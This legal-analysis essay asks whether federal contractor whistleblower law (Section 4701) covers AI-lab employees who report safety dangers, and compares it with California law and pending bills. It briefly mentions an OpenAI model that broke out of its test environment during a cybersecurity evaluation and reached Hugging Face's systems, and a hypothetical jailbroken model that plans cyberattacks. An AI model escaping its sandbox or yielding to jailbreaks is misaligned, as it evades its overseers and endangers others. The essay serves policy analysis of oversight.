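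Sales to civilian agencies fall under Section 4712, the parallel law for other agencies' contractors and grantees. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would make Claude available to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff. A private contractor runs Livermore for the Energy Department, so Anthropic employees would probably have to argue that their company is a subcontractor. A reprisal complaint would go to the Energy Department's Inspector General. Section 4712, like Section 4701, excludes some intelligence work, according to a notice from Nova Southeastern University, which is subject to the law because it receives federal money.

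### Which employees, which company and for how long

When a lab holds an ordinary defense contract, the main rule in Section 4701 does not require an employee to work on that contract, so it does not exclude a researcher who works only on the consumer chatbot. The section's intelligence exclusion suggests that Congress omitted this requirement deliberately, because there it did make the worker's tasks matter, by applying the exclusion to disclosures "discovered during contract" services.

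No court appears to have decided this, and a judge could find the result too broad for a law about defense contracting. The researcher's disclosure would also have to concern a subject the law covers. The most obvious is a danger to public safety, since someone who never sees the Pentagon work is unlikely to have evidence about how the lab manages it.

The company's structure can be a bigger obstacle to coverage than the researcher's job. The law applies to the "person" awarded the contract, which for a business normally means a particular legal entity. OpenAI's 2025 award went to OpenAI Public Sector LLC, but a safety researcher may have an employment contract with another company in the group. On a literal reading, that researcher is not an employee of the company that won the award.

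It is plausible that the group operates as a single employer, or that the company supplying the models and engineers is a subcontractor of the company that signed the agreement. Both possibilities depend on internal arrangements that the researcher may never have seen. A name such as "OpenAI for Government" does not show whether the business unit is a separate legal entity.

Section 4701 does not specify when the employer must be a contractor, which matters if the contract ends before the employer retaliates. An engineer might report falsified test results in May, on a contract that expires in June, and be fired in July. The lab might argue that it was no longer a contractor when it fired her. The definition of "contractor" favors the engineer, since the lab is still a person "awarded" a contract. If protection ended with the contract, an employer could wait until then to punish her.

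An engineer who first reports after the contract has ended is in a weaker position. The word "awarded", read literally, would still cover her, but it would also cover every company that had ever sold anything to the Pentagon, so a court would probably look for a limit. This could soon matter at the labs with 2025 awards. OpenAI's original completion date has passed, and Anthropic's two-year term would end in July 2027 even without the dispute. Any later contract or extension would change the answer.

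### Intelligence work

Section 4701 does not apply to the intelligence community, the agencies listed in 50 U.S.C. § 3003(4). Several of them are part of the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Reconnaissance Office and the intelligence units of the armed forces, as the employment law firm Zuckerman Law (2014) notes.

For employees of companies that work for these agencies, the exclusion removes protection only if the disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activity or if the employee discovered the information while providing services to such an agency.

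Suppose an engineer installing a lab's model on a classified Army supply network, under an ordinary contract, finds that the lab recorded a failed safety test as a pass. Section 4701 can protect her report to the Inspector General, because classified work is not necessarily intelligence work. The law would not protect the same report if she were installing the model for the NSA or an Army intelligence unit.

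Even with the exclusion, the law still covers some employees of a lab with an NSA contract. A colleague who discovers a danger in the consumer chatbot during civilian testing can make a protected disclosure. But if the engineer discovers the same danger during her NSA work, her disclosure isn't protected, even if the flaw has nothing to do with intelligence. Labs often build government and commercial products on the same underlying models, so two employees could report the same flaw and have different rights.

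A lab might also argue that any report about a model "relates to" intelligence activity if the NSA uses that model. That is a very broad reading of the phrase. In *Kappouta*, the Ninth Circuit read "related to" narrowly when that hurt the worker, and a worker could fairly ask for an equally narrow reading here. The defense procurement rules exclude disclosures relating to "an activity *or* an element" of the intelligence community, but the statute prevails over the rules, and its wording is narrower: "an activity *of* an element".

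An employee excluded from section 4701 may have other legal protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) describes separate protections for intelligence whistleblowers, including contractors. Section 4701 expressly leaves other rights intact. The Senate's 2026 bill would delete the exclusion.

### Classified information

Section 4701 gives no new right to disclose classified information, so the Army engineer needs a recipient who is on the statute's list and is authorized under other law to receive it.

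Limits on sharing classified information apply even to a report inside the company. The lab's head of compliance may qualify under the statute to receive the report but lack a security clearance. The engineer could tell him that a test record is false, if that fact is not itself classified, and share the system's purpose and the test data only with a cleared official. She would need to take the same care in a later reprisal complaint, which must identify the contract and describe what she disclosed.

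If a lab employee sends classified test data over an ordinary email account when making a report, the lab has a separate reason to discipline her. But it would still have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have disciplined her even without the protected part of her report.

Instead of firing a whistleblower, a lab might move her off a classified project, which may damage her career nearly as much. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees* predicts that courts will treat an action as a reprisal if it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from reporting. A transfer that reduced her pay or status, or cut off her access to her main work, could meet that standard.

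An executive order of November 2026 tells agencies to consider ending contracts with companies that fail to notify the White House of congressional requests or to follow its instructions on what to withhold, as Will (2026) reported in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. An executive order cannot repeal the statute's protection for an employee who goes to a member of Congress, but this one gives labs a commercial reason to control who answers a congressional committee. An engineer who replies to a committee on her own may find her employer less tolerant than before.

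## How much of the gap in AI whistleblower protection does it fill?

When Section 4701 covers a lab's employees, it can protect a warning about a serious danger even if the lab has broken no law. Advocates of AI whistleblower legislation see the lack of such protection as the biggest gap in current law, but prominent accounts of the problem leave out Section 4701.

### The gap

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks. They objected that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", although many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also objected to broad confidentiality agreements. Weeks earlier, news reports had revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign sweeping nondisparagement terms or lose vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI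 Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that one of the signers of the letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million by refusing the terms. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce them.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a paper for the legal think tank Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), similarly argues that the law often lags far behind new technology. When the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, it was unclear whether its practices were legal, and courts were still settling the legal position of its successors in 2005. An AI researcher who waits for a clear violation before giving a warning could give it too late to help.

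California law matters most in practice because most leading labs have their headquarters there. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California Labor Code § 1102.5 the most important existing protection for their employees. The statute forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company. It does not protect workers who report a danger that breaks no law or regulation.

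SB 53, the AI safety law that California enacted in September 2025, protects some reports of danger, but only from employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed events, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI pointed out that a similar list in a draft of SB 53 would not cover a model that gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and the enacted list doesn't cover that case either.

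### The argument from contractor law

Section 4701 has no such threshold. Its danger clause, which covers a "substantial and specific danger", uses nearly the same words as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. If a lab is a covered contractor, its employees may already have part of the protection the bill's supporters want.

After vetoing an AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a working group whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) comes close to this argument. The report says that conduct can pose serious risks without breaking any law, and suggests that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of whistleblower reports. Bullock and Arnold cite the laws covering federal employees and railroad workers as existing protections for reports of danger, but never mention defense contractors. Sayidali and colleagues write that private-sector protections are generally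 tied to kinds of wrongdoing that don't include AI safety warnings. That fairly describes most federal statutes, but Section 4701 is an exception.

Sayidali and colleagues answer the objection that AI risks are too uncertain to be "specific" by arguing that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. The *Chambers* decisions support this argument as long as the warning is detailed. But even Bullock and Arnold, who favor the standard, expect it will probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

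The reply works for some AI warnings and not others. A researcher might report that a named model passed a particular test of hacking ability, and that the lab will release it next month with safeguards that testers have already beaten. That researcher resembles the body armor designer whose disclosure the Federal Circuit cited with approval. It is much harder to make the case for a researcher who reports that the lab is racing toward superintelligence and may lose control of it, even if the researcher is sincere and well informed.

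Past incidents also help employees support their warnings. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who warned that the next model would run in the same kind of environment could cite that incident.

The value of this protection depends on what the employee reports and to whom. The four cases below assume that Section 4701 covers the employer.

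### An engineer reports false test results to a contracting officer

The easiest case is an engineer who tells the Pentagon's contracting officer that her lab gave the department false test results for a model the Pentagon was buying. The contracting officer is on the statute's list of recipients, and knowingly giving a federal agency materially false information is generally a crime. The false results also concern the product the Pentagon is paying for, so the report should satisfy the Ninth Circuit's test in *Kappouta*.

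She needs a reasonable belief that the lab broke the law. If it only skipped a test the contract required, she might be reporting a breach of contract, which the Inspector General found insufficient in Willowheart. An honest error in the results would raise the same difficulty, unless it was serious enough to suggest gross mismanagement.

Section 4701 fills little of the gap here, because the engineer is reporting illegal conduct and California's § 1102.5 would also protect that report. The federal statute matters more to an engineer outside California.

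The False Claims Act also protects employees, contractors and agents from retaliation for lawful efforts to stop fraud against the government. Those efforts can include complaints inside the company. A worker can sue without first going to an Inspector General and can win reinstatement and double back pay.

It also avoids much of the argument over the form of the AI agreements. The Act defines a "claim" as a request for money or property "whether under a contract or otherwise", so a false invoice under an other transaction agreement can qualify. But the falsehood has to be material to the government's decision to pay. If the Pentagon knew about the bad results and paid anyway, the lab would have a strong defense.

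The engineer can also sue on the government's behalf and share in what it recovers, usually 15 to 25 percent if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. The Act triples the government's damages, so if the false results cost the Pentagon $10 million, the recovery could reach $30 million before penalties. Her share would then be $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the department took over the case. She must file the lawsuit under seal, so she could not announce it to the press.

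### A researcher warns the Inspector General about a commercial model

The second case resembles a hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold. A company's internal tests show that, after a little "jailbreaking" (wording requests to get around the model's safeguards), its new model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its employees think users can easily evade, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. An employee confidentially reports the results to a government agency. Bullock and Arnold doubt that she would have any legal recourse if the company fired her.

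The researcher has a good argument under Section 4701 if her company is a covered defense contractor and she reports to the Pentagon's Inspector General. The tests identify the model, the kind of attack and the likely consequences, and having run them herself should help her show that her belief was reasonable. The main legal risk is that a court would require some link between the danger and a defense contract, although the clause does not mention one.

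The researcher should explain how the attacks could hurt people. The statute covers dangers to "public health or safety", and a lab could argue that stealing money or data endangers neither. A model that could shut down a hospital or a water system fits that wording far better than one that could empty bank accounts.

SB 53 would probably not help her. Damage in the tens of millions of dollars is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. Its cyberattack category covers attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, so it may exclude a model that assists a human hacker. Section 4701 fills more of the gap in this case than in the others.

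According to LawAI, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law may not qualify. Section 4701 should prevent the lab from firing her for the report, but there is no clear legal authority on whether it would also defeat a trade secrets lawsuit. She would be safer describing what the model can do than attaching its code or training details.

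Protecting whistleblowers also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on their warnings. The Pentagon's Inspector General oversees the Defense Department and has no general power to stop the release of a commercial model. Section 4701 doesn't create a formal channel for AI disclosures, which LawAI wants Congress to establish under an agency that can understand the information and handle it securely.

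### A researcher goes to an outside evaluator or a journalist

Section 4701 would not protect the same researcher for taking her results to a newspaper or a private organization that tests AI models, however serious the danger, because neither is on its list of recipients. Staff at a civilian government agency that evaluates AI models may not qualify as recipients either, unless they work for the agency's Inspector General or it is a law enforcement agency.

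This limit matters because safety researchers often work closely with people outside their company. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI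 said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

These accounts don't settle why OpenAI dismissed the researchers or exactly what they disclosed, and both questions would matter under any whistleblower law.

An employee who plans to speak to an outsider can first report the danger to the Inspector General or the company's compliance staff. That report would remain protected even if she later went to the press. But the company could argue that it fired her for the later disclosure, and a clear confidentiality rule it had enforced against others would help it prove this.

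### An employee refuses to work on a military use

Section 4701 does not protect an employee who simply refuses an assignment. An engineer who refuses for reasons of conscience to work on a lawful targeting system has no claim under the statute if the lab fires her for refusing.

If the work is illegal, she may have a claim under California's § 1102.5, which protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate the law. She could also report the suspected violation to a listed recipient, and Section 4701 would then protect her for the report, though not for the refusal. If the lab fired her after she did both, the two sides would argue over whether the report or the refusal led to the firing.

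### Bills to amend Section 4701

Congress is close to protecting some refusals. S. 874, from Senators Gary Peters and Chuck Grassley, passed the Senate on April 29, 2026, and the House received it on May 4 and held it at the desk, according to The Lobby News' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2026). The Senate then passed a nearly identical bill, S. 4631, on May 21. The second bill looks like a correction, because it replaces a different numbered paragraph of Section 4701 than the text of S. 874 in Bill Sponsor's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2026) does. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on July 20.

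| Issue | Section 4701 now | Senate bills | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an unlawful order | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Former employees | Not mentioned | Covered if the protected act came before termination | Same as the Senate |
| Advance agreements to arbitrate | Not mentioned | Cannot waive the worker's rights or forum | Same as the Senate |
| Intelligence exclusion | In force | Deleted | Kept |
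| Reprisals requested by officials | Prohibited, with an exception for nondiscretionary directives | No official may request one | Same as the Senate |
| Other transaction agreements | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The new right to refuse covers only orders that would require the employee to violate a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant. It would protect an engineer who refuses to sign a false test report, but not one who refuses to build a lawful weapon. The clause on refusals also omits the "reasonably believes" wording that applies to disclosures, so an employee who refuses an order after honestly misreading the law might have no protection.

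Protection for former employees would help someone who made a report, left the lab and then faced a bad reference or a threat to her equity. It would not help someone who first spoke up after leaving, as many AI whistleblowers may prefer to do.

As introduced, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (S. 874) had a separate sentence making advance agreements to arbitrate these disputes unenforceable. A Senate committee dropped that sentence, but the remaining text still bars waiver of the "forum", including by a "predispute arbitration agreement". This wording counters the usual argument that arbitration only changes who hears the claim, though an employer might still cite the deletion to defend an arbitration agreement.

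The bills would also protect contractors and subcontractors themselves. A lab that reported a larger contractor's false test results could then have a claim if the contractor retaliated by canceling the lab's subcontract.

The most important disagreement between the chambers is over intelligence work. The National Whistleblower Center told supporters in *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) that both the House and Senate bills would end the intelligence exclusion. But the text of the House bill, H.R. 5578, in the Congressional Record (2026) keeps the exclusion.

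None of these bills would settle whether an other transaction agreement counts as a contract. They define a new class of "protected individual" but still rely on the words "contractor", "subcontractor", "grantee" and "subgrantee". They do add people who work under a "personal services agreement" as well as a personal services contract, so a lab could argue that Congress had once again expanded the list without including other transactions.

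The House debated S. 4631 on November 30. The chair ruled that it had passed by voice vote, but a member objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the recorded vote, according to *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). *Floor Activity Summary* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) shows no vote on the bill on December 3, and the House planned to resume legislative business on December 8.

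Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) listed the bill on the schedule "as amended". If the House passes an amended version, the Senate must agree to it before it can become law. An amendment that copied H.R. 5578 would keep the intelligence exclusion.

### Bills written for AI

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees based on their work on AI, so they would not need to prove that their lab had a defense contract. That would remove the problem of other transaction agreements and cover labs that do no government work.

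The bill would also protect reports on more subjects. According to Bullock and Arnold, it covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It separately covers security weaknesses that could let a foreign country or another bad actor steal a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how the model behaves. Section 4701 mentions neither national security nor stolen weights, so an employee reporting either would have to show a danger to public safety or a problem with a defense contract.

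The bill may be narrower than Section 4701 in one respect. Section 4701 protects employees who disclose evidence of a danger, while the bill's wording, as Bullock and Arnold describe it, concerns the company's failure to deal with the danger. A lab could argue that it was already responding when the employee made the report. The bill would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups either.

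In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as S.Amdt. 6115, an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as must-pass legislation. The amendment would protect contractors as well as employees, which matters at companies that hire outside specialists to test their models.

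The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues considered it a step forward but preferred Grassley's bill, and in August 2026 they were still urging Congress to close gaps in all three proposals.
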